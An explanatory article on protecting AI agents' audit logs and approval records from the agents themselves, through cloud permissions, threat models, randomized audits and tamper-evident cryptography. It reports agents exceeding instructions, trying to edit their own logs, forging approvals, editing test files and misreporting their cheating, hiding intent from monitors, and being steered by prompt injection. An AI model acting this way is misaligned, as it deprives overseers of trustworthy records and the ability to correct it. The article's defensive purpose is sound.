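# Keeping AI agents' audit logs and approval records outside the agents' own permissions

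## Audit logs, approval records and the permissions that protect them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, call services and change data. Companies use agents to release software, move files and send email. An agent's mistakes take effect as soon as it acts, often before anyone has looked, so people need records to find out later what happened. An audit log is a time-ordered record of who did what to which resource, kept for later review. An approval record is stored evidence that a named person or policy allowed a specific action. A reviewer cannot rely on either one if the agent's own permissions let it rewrite them, so security engineers try to keep both outside those permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the wider aim auditability, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct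 and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it works and afterwards.

### What the records look like

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program called the runtime sends the model a list of messages containing the instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the list and sends the list back. This repeats until the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit. The model only produces text, so every effect on a server or database goes through the runtime and the credentials it holds.

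The runtime can keep a log of these steps. So can the systems on which the agent acts. CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), records the actions that users, roles and services take in a customer's account. This entry is a shortened version of one in AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples*:

```
"eventTime": "2023-07-19T21:35:03Z",
"userIdentity": {"type": "IAMUser", "userName": "Terry"},
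"eventSource": "cloudtrail.amazonaws.com",
"eventName": "UpdateTrail",
"requestParameters": {"name": "myTrail2"},
"errorCode": "TrailNotFoundException"
```

Terry tried to change the settings of a CloudTrail trail, which delivers log entries as files to a storage bucket. The request failed because no trail of that name existed, but CloudTrail still recorded the attempt. The entry gives the time, user, action and resource, but has no field for whether anyone had approved the change.

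An approval record supplies that. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a teaching example in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand, and an authorization server, a separate service that issues permissions, stores each approval as a grant. Set out as a list, the server's entry for one email holds these facts:

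```
grant:        g-5531
approved by:  user:alvarez
approved at:  10:02:11
covers:       the email's recipient and the hash of its attachment
```

A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. The firm's mail gateway logged a delivery four seconds after the approval, with the same recipient and hash, so a reviewer can tie the approval to the action. For another email in the example, the agent's log holds only a confirmation in the chat interface under Alvarez's account, and the authorization server has no matching grant. Zhao counts that email as a breach of the policy, provided the server's log is complete. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so it shows little more than that somebody or something triggered an event under that account.

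### How cloud permissions work

The permissions that the cloud platform enforces determine whether an agent can alter such records. A cloud account holds resources, such as servers, databases and storage buckets, and the identities that may use them. A principal is any identity (a user, role, service or agent) to which an administrator can grant permissions. A policy is a document that lists which actions a principal may or may not take on which resources.

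AWS's *How IAM works* describes how IAM, the platform's identity and access management service, handles a principal's request. IAM first authenticates the principal, then compares the request with every policy that applies. It denies requests by default, with a general exception for the root user who owns the account. A policy that allows the action overrides the default, and a policy that explicitly denies the action overrides any that allow it. A request from one account to a resource in another needs permission from policies in both accounts, so administrator rights in one give no rights in the other. The edge of an account can therefore serve as a trust boundary, separating what a principal can change from what it cannot.

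Programs usually act through roles. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that provides temporary credentials. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, an administrator creates the role, chooses who may use it, lists the permitted actions and attaches the role to a virtual machine. Software on the machine fetches the credentials and uses them to sign its requests. Each machine can have only one role, but many machines can share a role.

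Like other software on that machine, an agent's runtime signs requests with the role's credentials, and IAM checks them against the role's policies. These checks don't depend on whether the model chose an action because the user asked for it or because the model misread a web page. The agent therefore holds every permission of the role it runs under, including those its task never needs. The same checks can also protect the owner. In an AWS example, an application can read a bucket of photographs but cannot write to it, because the attached role permits only reading. According to AWS, a company can also add a session policy to restrict a role's permissions further for a single session. Somebody has to set up these restrictions, however, and AWS notes that developers sometimes grant more permissions than the application requires when they first create a role.

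*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes which agent sent a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy and delegation permit the particular action. An agent with a valid credential can pass authentication while doing something that no person asked it to do.

Telling an agent to leave its records alone does not change its permissions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three hosted models the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and asked each to judge 150 test cases five times. The models permitted 349 (78.1%) of the 447 dangerous operations on which they returned a readable decision. Because they were judging prepared cases, this figure does not estimate how often deployed agents misbehave.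 But an instruction that fails this often in a test is not a substitute for a denial that IAM enforces on every request.

### What a reviewer needs from a record

AWS calls the integrity, completeness and availability of log files crucial for forensic and auditing purposes. A reviewer also needs attribution, which links each entry to the actor who performed the action. Zhao's email example includes a failure of each, and the failures have different causes.

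Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. In the example, the agent signs its log and links the entries with hashes, and the log passes verification. But no outside party holds a copy of the log's fingerprint, so the reviewer cannot rule out that someone rewrote the whole log and signed it again.

Completeness means that every event that should have been recorded was recorded. The firm's mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three, so the log is incomplete even if all three entries are genuine. Zhao notes that financial auditors make the same distinction, testing separately whether recorded events occurred and whether all events were recorded. Records can also go missing without anyone hiding them. Jing measured an append-only log file to which several processes wrote at once,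 and it silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Those rates come from one researcher's test of one implementation, but the cause is an ordinary software fault that could occur wherever processes share a log file without coordination.

The gateway's record also does not show whether the agent or a person sent the unlogged fourth email, since a person may have used the same account. Cloud logs have a similar weakness. According to AWS, its log entries show whether a request came from the account's root user, an individual user, a role or another service. If an agent and an engineer work under the same role, the reviewer needs a further detail, such as separate session names, to tell them apart.

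Availability means that the reviewer can obtain the record when it is needed. In the example, one hour of the authorization server's log is lost during a storage migration, and an email from that hour has no surviving grant. Zhao marks the email undecidable because a grant may have existed and been lost with the log.

### Separation of duties and the append-only log

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both carry out a sensitive action and approve or record it. A clerk who both pays invoices and keeps the ledger can pay a friend and enter the payment as a purchase of paper. If one person approves the payment, another makes it, and the approval sits in a file that the payer cannot edit, the same fraud needs two people to cooperate. Jing traces the concept to accounting and financial workflow, from which it passed into computer-security catalogues, and applies it to agents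 by dividing the work among a planner that drafts an action, a gate that rules on it, an executor that performs it and an auditor that reviews the record. The agent cannot write to the gate's policy or the record.

The rule works less well for agents than for people, partly because one employee cannot easily act as two. A company can run one agent to request and another to approve, but according to an industry analysis that Jing cites, agents can get around the rule by routing approvals through one another. Giving the two agents different names does little if both run under the same role, because they then have the same permissions.

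Operating systems offer a closer technical precedent. Many programs on one computer need to write to its logs, but none should be able to alter its own past entries. Pirch and colleagues list the usual protections. On Linux, an administrator can mark a log file append-only, so programs can add lines at the end but can't edit or remove earlier ones. Strict permissions on the log directory keep other programs out, and mandatory access control adds system-wide rules that ordinary users cannot relax. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these protections from outside the programs, so a faulty or hostile program cannot exempt itself.

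In many open-source agents that people run on their own machines, the model's output, tools, memory and file access all have the same level of trust. Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the runtime should have write access to the log, and that the log should be on storage that is append-only or tamper-evident, so that later changes are either prevented or detectable. They found that most of these agents keep a simple log file without comparable protection. In tests of four widely used ones, an attacker working through the agent could tamper with the log files of three. Setting the append-only attribute on a log file stops ordinary programs from altering earlier entries, but not an agent with administrator rights, which can remove the attribute.

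### A deployment agent with too much reach

Suppose a company uses a deployment agent to release its software. The agent's role has administrator rights in one AWS account, because releases touch servers, networks and databases, and nobody wanted a release to fail for lack of a permission. CloudTrail delivers the account's log files to a storage bucket in the same account. Before each release, a manager fills in a form that adds a row to an approvals table in a database there. The agent reads the row, performs the release and marks the row as used, which requires write access to the table. Each choice is convenient, but together they put almost every record of the agent's work within its own permissions.

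| Record | Could the agent change it? | Trace of a change under default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Trail settings | Yes; it could switch the trail off or alter what it logs | An entry in the account's event history for 90 days |
| Log files in the bucket | Yes; it could delete or replace them | An event-history entry if the whole bucket goes, none for a single file |
| Rows in the approvals table | Yes; it could add, edit or delete them | None in CloudTrail |
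| CloudTrail event history | No | Not applicable |

The table follows from AWS's documentation. AWS warns that holders of the full-access policy for CloudTrail can disable or reconfigure the most important auditing functions in their accounts, and the deployment agent's administrator rights include those permissions. The exception is the event history, which *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes as an immutable record, on by default, of the past 90 days of management events in one AWS Region. Management events include the creation, modification and deletion of resources such as servers and users. Operations on the contents of a resource are data events, which trails do not log by default, according to *Understanding CloudTrail events*. *Logging data events* lists activity on individual stored files and on tables in DynamoDB, an AWS database, among the data events that a customer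 must select. If the approvals table is a DynamoDB table and the company has not selected it, a changed row leaves no entry in either the trail or the event history.

Suppose a reviewer investigating a bad release finds a row in the approvals table with the manager's name and a plausible time. If the agent can write to that table, the reviewer cannot tell from the row whether the manager filled in the form or the agent wrote the entry. Zhao proves more generally that if the same records fit one history in which a claim is true and another in which it is false, no sound method that reads only those records can decide the claim. A record from a writer outside the agent's control can resolve the question, though Zhao's model assumes that this writer is accurate. Even when the agent followed every rule, its owner cannot prove it from records the agent could have written.

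### Preventing a change and detecting one

AWS sorts its advice on CloudTrail into "preventative" and "detective" practices. Preventative practices take away the ability to make a change. The company could send its logs to a log archive, a separate cloud account that holds other accounts' logs, and give access only to a few trusted administrators. The deployment agent would then have no rights in the account that holds the logs. The company could also use immutable storage, where an object can't be overwritten or deleted until its retention period ends.

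Detection reveals a change to a record after it happens but does not prevent it. CloudTrail can hash each log file and sign the result, so a reviewer can later tell whether a file has changed or gone missing. This check does not restore a deleted file, so the reviewer may never learn what it contained. Detection is still useful when prevention fails, for instance because an archive administrator makes a mistake, and a prompt alert may let someone stop an agent before it does more damage.

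Immutable storage and hash checks don't correct an entry that was false from the start. If the agent writes a row stating that the manager approved a release, immutable storage will preserve that row for years and a hash check will confirm that it hasn't changed. Detecting the forged row also depends on where the evidence is stored. The company could configure CloudTrail to record every write to the approvals table, so that a forged row would leave a log entry showing the agent's role. As things stand, CloudTrail would deliver that entry to the bucket that the agent administers.

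## Who could change the record, and what each could do

The deployment agent's role has permission to delete log files and edit the approvals table. Whether this causes harm depends on who uses the role and why. Security engineers describe each possibility in a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what access they have and what they want. The five main threats to agent records are an agent that makes a mistake, an agent steered by malicious text, an agent that pursues its task against instructions, an outsider with stolen administrator credentials, and an insider or the operating company itself. A defence that stops one may not stop another.

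### When the damage comes through the agent

An agent that makes a mistake has all the permissions of its role and no motive to damage anything. It misreads a request and acts on the wrong resource. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists altered data, deleted files and misallocated resources among the possible results. Small mistakes spread quickly because agents work fast and across many systems at once. If an engineer asks the deployment agent to free some storage, it might delete a bucket of old log files along with the old software builds. The main risk is to availability, and also to completeness if the agent switches off an audit trail that looks like a leftover. Integrity is less at risk because accidents rarely produce plausible false entries. The agent also has no reason to hide what it did, so a reviewer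 can often work out what happened from other records.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions into text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Surapani and colleagues explain the danger by placing the parties in layers of authority, with the user at the top, then the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and finally the tools and services. Authority should pass down from the user and narrow at each step. An email inbox belongs to the bottom layer, as something the agent may read, but a message in it can contain instructions that the agent carries out with the user's authority. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a version of the confused deputy, an old security problem in which a program uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

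The attacker therefore needs no credentials, because the agent uses its own permissions to serve the attacker's purpose, such as stealing data and delaying discovery of the theft. All four properties are at risk. Attribution is at risk in an unusual way, because a log entry can correctly name the agent's role and still omit whose text led to the action. Surapani and colleagues propose tracking, for each tool call, who delegated authority to whom and where the content that prompted the call came from. An entry that names only the agent's role records part of the delegation and nothing about the content's origin.

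An agent can also break its instructions without any attacker, because a forbidden step would help it finish its task. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for observing agents at the operating-system level, describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent that already had the correct data uploaded it to a public website without authorization, just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, several agents were told to use only local files, but a fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. An agent on a user's machine typically has that user's privileges, so its permissions might not prevent such a shortcut.

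Those two cases concern data that left the company's systems. An agent also has a reason to change its own log if it expects a reviewer to withhold credit because of what the log contains. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a criminological study of cheating by AI models, notes that some agents in a July 2026 incident tried to modify their local logs. Such changes mainly threaten the log's integrity and completeness. Approval records are also at risk, since an agent that cannot continue without an approval has a reason to forge one.

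### People with administrator rights

An outsider with stolen administrator credentials can do whatever the real administrator can do, which is often more than any agent can. The usual motive for changing the record is to stay unnoticed while stealing data or preparing to extort money. Attribution fails from the first action, even if the intruder never touches the log, because the log names the administrator. Whether the other three properties fail depends on which accounts the credentials open. If the stolen credentials belong to someone who administers both the deployment account and the log archive, the intruder can reach both, so a separate archive protects against this outsider only if its administrators use different credentials.

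An insider starts with legitimate access. *Audit Games* (2013) models an audit as a game in which each side anticipates the other, using the example of a hospital that audits an employee for violating patients' privacy by looking at their records. With agents, the insider might be a manager who approved a bad release and now wishes the approval had never existed, or an engineer who did something improper under the agent's role and expects the agent to be blamed. The manager threatens the integrity of the approval record, and the engineer threatens attribution. An archive administrator with something to hide can threaten all four properties.

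The operating company has the most power over the record. It owns the accounts, appoints the administrators, chooses which events to log and decides how long to keep them. It has a motive to change the record when a customer, a regulator or a court asks what its agent did. Separating the log from the agent does not prevent the company from doing so. The company may be able to prove that the agent could not have altered the log, but this does not show that the company left it unaltered. The log's completeness is hardest to protect, because the company can keep an event out of the record by never logging it.

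An outside checker can help, but its independence depends on who hires it. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their loan packages and switched to a more compliant agency if one refused the top rating. Scholl is arguing against a market of private auditors for AI developers and does not discuss logs, but a company that selects, pays and can replace the checker of its logs would put that checker under similar pressure.

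### From creation to reading

A record passes through five stages, and a different permission matters at each.

**Creation.** When the cloud platform writes the entry, the important permission is the right to configure logging, which includes switching it off and choosing which events it covers. When the agent's runtime or an application writes the entry, the important permission is write access, which allows its holder to add false entries. The deployment agent can configure logging for the trail and write to the approvals table.

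**Delivery.** The entry then travels from the service that produced it to the place where the company keeps it. Anyone who can change the destination, or the policy that lets the logging service write there, can keep entries out of the archive. A failure at this stage can be hard to notice because entries are missing but no file is damaged. Delivery speed also matters. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI's automated review of its internal coding agents arrives about 30 minutes after the work. If the agents in such an arrangement could edit their own logs, they would have about half an hour to do so before the review.

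A principal can change records in storage if it has the right to overwrite or delete them, or the right to change the storage's access policy, which lets it grant itself the other two. A company therefore has to remove all three rights from its agent, not only the right to delete.

The company sets a retention period, after which the platform may delete the files. Permission to shorten that period or lift a lock before it ends needs watching. Too short a period can also defeat an investigation without anyone acting in bad faith. If files expire after 30 days and a customer complains after 60, the reviewer has no files to examine.

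The reviewer needs permission to read the files and, if the company encrypts them, to use the decryption key. This access should not depend on the agent or the people who run it. The agent rarely needs to read the archive, and it should not be able to read the plan for the next audit.

However well a company protects the log, a reviewer who reads the agent's own account instead gets the agent's version of events. Help Net Security reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, of how developers review code that agents write. The agent submits its work with an account of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intent.

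The volume of records pushes reviewers towards summaries. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the work of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, after agents from an OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read the material. According to *AgentSpy*, models used as judges can also miss details and be misled by hostile text in the tool outputs they read. Prompt injection is therefore a risk for the automated reader as well as for the agent.

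### Where each defence stops helping

Companies mostly rely on four defences: a separate account, immutable storage, signatures and an outside witness. A signature is a code that the holder of a secret key computes from a file, and it no longer matches if the file changes. An outside witness is a party that the log's owner doesn't control and that keeps copies of the log's fingerprint and length. The table shows where each defence fails or falls short. Two of the agent threats share a row because they involve the same permissions and differ only in where the motive comes from.

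| Threat model | Separate account | Immutable storage | Signatures | Outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that errs | Cannot supply entries if the agent switched logging off | Keeps mistaken entries along with correct ones | Reveal a damaged file but cannot restore it | Reveals a loss but cannot restore the entries |
| Agent steered by malicious text, or acting against instructions | Fails if the agent's role also has rights in the archive | Keeps entries that the agent wrote falsely | Fail if the agent can use the signing key | Cannot expose an entry that was false when written |
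| Outsider with administrator credentials | Fails if the credentials also open the archive | Fails if an administrator can lift the lock | Fail if the credentials give use of the key | Covers only entries that existed at its last copy |
| Insider | Fails if the insider administers the archive | Fails if the insider can lift the lock | Fail if the insider controls the key | Covers only entries that existed at its last copy |
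| Operating company | No protection, since the company owns both accounts | Holds only if the cloud provider enforces the lock against the owner | No protection if the company holds the key | Cannot reveal events that the company never logged |

A separate account protects the record most against agents and least against the operator. An outside witness is the only one of the four measures that the operator does not run on its own account, but it can detect changes, not prevent them.

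The company also has to apply the table to each record separately. If it moves its CloudTrail files to an archive account but leaves the approvals table where it was, the agent can no longer delete the files already in the archive. However, it can still switch off the trail if its role allows that, and it can still add a row to the approvals table with the manager's name on it.

### Auditing an agent that can conceal

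Keeping evidence safe has a further use if agents respond to the prospect of an audit. Gans and Holden study this with an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35878, October 2026). In the model, a provider sets an agent's objective and audits some of its actions at random. The agent can take an authorised path or commit a violation, which it can spend effort hiding.

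Under the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, a violation isn't worth committing if the expected sanction (the sanction multiplied by the chance of suffering it) exceeds the gain. An enforcer can therefore inspect rarely if the sanction is large enough. Sanctions on people can only be so large, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth and an employee can refuse a job whose penalties are too harsh. These limits largely disappear for an AI agent, because its provider sets the size of the sanctions in its training objective.

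As audits become more likely, the agent gives up violations that no longer benefit it. The remaining violations carry a greater risk of discovery, so the agent puts more effort into hiding them and conceals them better. An auditor who finds less evidence per inspection therefore cannot conclude that the agents have improved. Market Business News makes the same point in its account of the paper.

In the model, rare random audits deter every type of agent under three conditions:

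- Evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn before it acts which actions the provider will audit.
- The provider can make the sanctions in the agent's objective large enough.

Storing the log outside the agent's permissions helps meet the first condition, and keeping the audit schedule out of the agent's reach helps meet the second. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) presents a payment and audit scheme for long-running agents. Its audits are randomised for the same reason, because a predictable audit is equivalent to no audit for an agent that games the system.

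If an agent can easily erase the evidence, larger sanctions do not help, because they almost never apply. Gans and Holden conclude that deterrence must then come from making concealment harder, removing ways to conceal, or reducing the gain from misconduct. One way to reduce the gain is to give the agent credit for stopping and reporting that a task is impossible. If it earns credit only for completing the task, and the worst outcome of trying a forbidden route is forfeiting that credit, it loses nothing by trying. If it can also earn credit for an honest report, it risks losing that credit by trying the forbidden route.

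#### A numerical illustration

The following figures are the author's own illustration, not Gans and Holden's, and they simplify the model to a choice between hiding a violation and not hiding it. An agent that obeys scores zero. One agent would gain 8 points from a violation and another would gain 15. An audit always finds an open violation. Hiding one costs the agent 6 points of effort and lowers the chance that an audit finds it. The expected costs are:

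- open violation: audit rate × sanction
- concealed violation: 6 + audit rate × chance that the audit finds it × sanction

Each agent chooses the cheaper way to violate, and obeys if even that costs more than the gain.

| Audit rate | Sanction | Chance that an audit finds a concealed violation | Cost if open | Cost if concealed | Agent with gain of 8 | Agent with gain of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
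| 5% | 100 | 40% | 5 | 8 | Violates openly | Violates openly |
| 20% | 100 | 40% | 20 | 14 | Obeys | Violates and conceals |
| 1% | 2,500 | 40% | 25 | 16 | Obeys | Obeys |
| 1% | 2,500 | 0% | 25 | 6 | Violates and conceals | Violates and conceals |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% stops the agent with less to gain and leads the other to conceal its violations. Audits then detect only 40% of the violations they examine, down from all of them. In the third row, the provider audits one action in a hundred, and both agents obey because the sanction is large and some evidence survives. In the fourth row, the agents can erase everything. An agent then loses 6 points by concealing a violation, whatever the audit rate or the sanction, and both agents violate. Giving agents 10 points for stopping would change that, because the second agent would gain only 5 points more from violating than from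 stopping, which is less than the 6 points it would lose by concealing the violation.

The audit schedule matters as much as the evidence. If the agents in the third row could read it, they would follow the rules on the one action in a hundred that the provider planned to check and break them on the other ninety-nine at no risk.

#### How far the model reaches

Gans and Holden offer a prediction, but they did not run an experiment on agents or test a company's controls. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed. They argue that their conditions identify what failed in the attack on Hugging Face, but explaining one incident after the fact is weaker support than a test.

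The model describes an agent that weighs gains against sanctions, which is closest to an agent that pursues its task against instructions. Audits can find an agent's mistakes but can't deter them, because the agent did not choose to make them. When an attacker steers the agent through malicious text, the sanctions in the agent's objective do not fall on the attacker. Many companies also can't meet the condition on sanctions. A company that rents an AI model from a developer can choose where to keep its logs and when to audit, but it usually has no control over the objective on which the developer trained the AI model.

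The result does not carry over to the operating company either. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that monitors a firm and can sanction it only up to a limit. The firm may comply fully, cause harm until the regulator recognises it, or keep redesigning its conduct so that the regulator has to detect each new version. A partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, especially when people must review every case the AI flags and there are too few reviewers. In that model, better monitoring of an operator leads to full compliance less readily than it does for an agent whose sanctions the provider can set at will.

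### Instructions and training as an alternative

A developer might object that this separation addresses the wrong problem. If training made agents honest and they were clearly instructed to leave their logs alone, a company could do without the extra accounts, keys and administrators. Training would also prevent some of the harm, whereas a protected log only helps people understand it afterwards.

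Evidence suggests that training helps. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* describes a method that teaches agents to flag their own violations. The evaluation covered thousands of runs, many with more than 100 tool calls, in 15 environments unlike those used in training. The method significantly reduced undetected successful attacks, did better than monitoring by a separate model of similar ability, and had little effect on performance on ordinary tasks.

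A reduction still leaves some attacks undetected, and an agent's log matters most when the agent fails to report one of them. Written instructions are weaker still, as Jing's test of explicit approval rules showed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* examined models that cheated on programming tasks, by special-casing the solution or editing the test file against instructions, and compared what they did with what they reported. Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 84% of its cheating episodes and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none. Some reports described code as following the specification when it did not. A company that relied on such reports would have learned about most of Kimi K3's cheating and very little of Gemini 3.6 Flash's.

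The researchers could make that comparison because they recorded every action outside the container, the closed environment where the agents worked. Without a record that the agent can't change, a developer can't reliably tell whether training for honesty has succeeded. Training against an imperfect check can make matters worse. The study cites Baker and colleagues, who found that optimising a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

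Training an agent also doesn't stop an intruder from using an administrator's credentials, a manager from editing an approval, or a company from deleting its own files. Against the agent itself, training and restricted permissions work together. In Gans and Holden's model, the provider uses training to set the sanctions and the credit for stopping, but the sanctions deter an agent only if the evidence survives.

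## What cryptography can and cannot prove about a log

If the deployment agent keeps a log on the machine where it runs and can edit the file, cryptography can't prevent an edit, but it can let a reviewer detect one. This requires keeping something the agent can't alter, such as a key or a copy of a fingerprint, somewhere else. The methods differ mainly in what is kept elsewhere and who holds it.

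### Hash chains

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed.

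A log grows all the time, and hashing the whole file again after every entry would be wasteful. In a hash chain, the logging program instead hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

H is the hash function, the two bars mean joining the two pieces end to end, and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a string of zeros. Each hash depends on all the entries so far and their order.

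The following example uses an artificially simple hash so that the arithmetic fits on paper: add the previous hash to the number in the entry, multiply by 37 and keep the last three digits. (A real hash is far harder to reverse.) The agent's log has three entries, which state that it deleted 12, 480 and 5 files:

```
h(1) = 37 × (0 + 12)    =    444  ->  444
h(2) = 37 × (444 + 480) = 34,188  ->  188
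h(3) = 37 × (188 + 5)   =  7,141  ->  141
```

Someone then changes 480 to 48. A reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 37 × (444 + 48) = 18,204, so the hash should be 204, but the file has 188. If the editor replaces 188 with 204, the break moves to entry 3, where 37 × (204 + 5) = 7,733 gives 733 instead of 141. Once the editor replaces that hash too, the reviewer finds no break.

| Entry | Original log | Entry 2 edited | Entry 2 edited, chain rebuilt |
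|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 files, hash 444 | 12 files, hash 444 | 12 files, hash 444 |
| 2 | 480 files, hash 188 | 48 files, hash 188 | 48 files, hash 204 |
| 3 | 5 files, hash 141 | 5 files, hash 141 | 5 files, hash 733 |
| Reviewer's check | Consistent | Break at entry 2 | Consistent |

Rebuilding the chain works just as well with SHA-256, because anyone can compute it. The chain exposes an editor who can change only part of the file, or who doesn't recompute the rest. An agent that can rewrite the whole file only needs to do a small extra calculation. It can remove the most recent entries without recalculating anything, since entries 1 and 2 of the original log form a valid chain without entry 3.

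### Signatures and who can use the key

A secret key prevents an outsider from passing off a rebuilt chain as the original. A message authentication code (MAC) is created and checked with the same key, whereas a digital signature is created with a private key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signer needs to sign only the latest hash, because that hash depends on all the entries. Someone who edits the log without the key can recompute the chain but can't sign the new final hash.

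Signing protects the log from the agent only if the agent can't use the key, which is a stricter condition than being unable to read it. If a program on the agent's machine signs whatever the agent passes to it, the agent can get a valid signature on a false history without seeing the key. The company should run the signer as a separate service under another principal. That service should keep its own copy of the latest hash, accept new entries and refuse to sign a replacement for an old one. Amazon acts as the separate signer for its customers when it signs CloudTrail's digest files, which list the hashes of log files.

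A signature on an old version of the log stays valid after new entries are added. If the service signed the log after entry 2 and again after entry 3, someone can delete the third entry with its signature and present the older file, which passes every check. The holder of the key can also sign two different histories and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator, which cryptographers call equivocation. Each history looks genuine on its own, so the deception can be detected only by comparing them.

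### Forward integrity

Sometimes the machine that writes the log has to hold the key, for example because it is often offline. An intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key. Forward integrity means that entries written before the break-in stay protected. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, Bellare and Yee (2001) formally define and construct schemes whose keys change over time, and apply them to access logs.

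Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a computationally cheap scheme of this kind. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key, A(1), with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry i, the logging machine extends the hash chain and computes a MAC of the new hash with key A(i).
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and erases A(i) beyond recovery.

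The trusted machine knows the starting key, so it can compute all the later ones and check every entry. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only A(501). Because a hash can't be run backwards, the intruder can't obtain A(500) or any earlier key, and so can't forge an old entry. If the intruder deletes entries 401 to 500, the next entry would need a MAC made with A(401), which the intruder doesn't have, so the trusted machine notices the gap when it next receives the log. When the logging machine closes a log properly, it writes a final record and erases the last key, which prevents an intruder from passing off a shortened log as a finished one. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who gains control before the machine has replaced the current key can still alter the latest entry.

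Forward integrity does not protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder can make the machine write anything. Suppose the deployment agent reads a malicious web page at 14:05 and follows its instructions to take over the logging program. If that program had already recorded the visit and moved on to the next key, the reviewer can trust that entry. Any later entry could be false and still carry a valid code. If an agent controlled the logging program from the first entry, no part of the log is protected. Forward integrity is therefore better suited to a break-in partway through the log than to an agent with standing access to its own logging program.

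If the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, the scheme's inventors recommend sending each entry there immediately instead. An agent that works through cloud services usually has such a connection. The evolving key is more useful for an agent on a laptop that spends hours offline.

The trusted machine remains a weak point because anyone who knows the starting key can forge the whole log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it, so a customer or an auditor can check the entries without being able to write them.

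### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, a reviewer needs all the entries or hashes in between. For a busy agent that is a lot of data, and the company may not want to show an outsider the entire log. A Merkle tree solves both problems by arranging the hashes differently. The logging program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. This is the tree for eight entries:

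```
                        root
                 /                \
           h(1-4)                  h(5-8)
          /      \                /      \
      h(1-2)    h(3-4)        h(5-6)    h(7-8)
      /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
     1     2   3     4       5     6   7     8
```

An **inclusion proof** shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the company gives the reviewer the entry and the hashes of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The reviewer hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get h(3-4), combines that with h(1-2) to get h(1-4), and combines that with h(5-8) to get the root. If this root matches the one the reviewer obtained earlier, entry 3 is in the log in exactly that form. The reviewer learns nothing about the other seven entries except these three hashes.

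Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Eight entries (2³) need three hashes, and 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) need 20. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

A **consistency proof** shows that the log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose a reviewer recorded the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The old root is h(1-4) in the new tree. The company supplies h(5-8), and the reviewer combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. If anyone has changed, removed or reordered one of the first four entries, the result won't match. When the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the new tree, the proof needs more hashes, but only a few more each time the log doubles.

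Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted the tree to logs kept by an untrusted party. They tested a prototype on 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures, so such a log could keep up with many agents.

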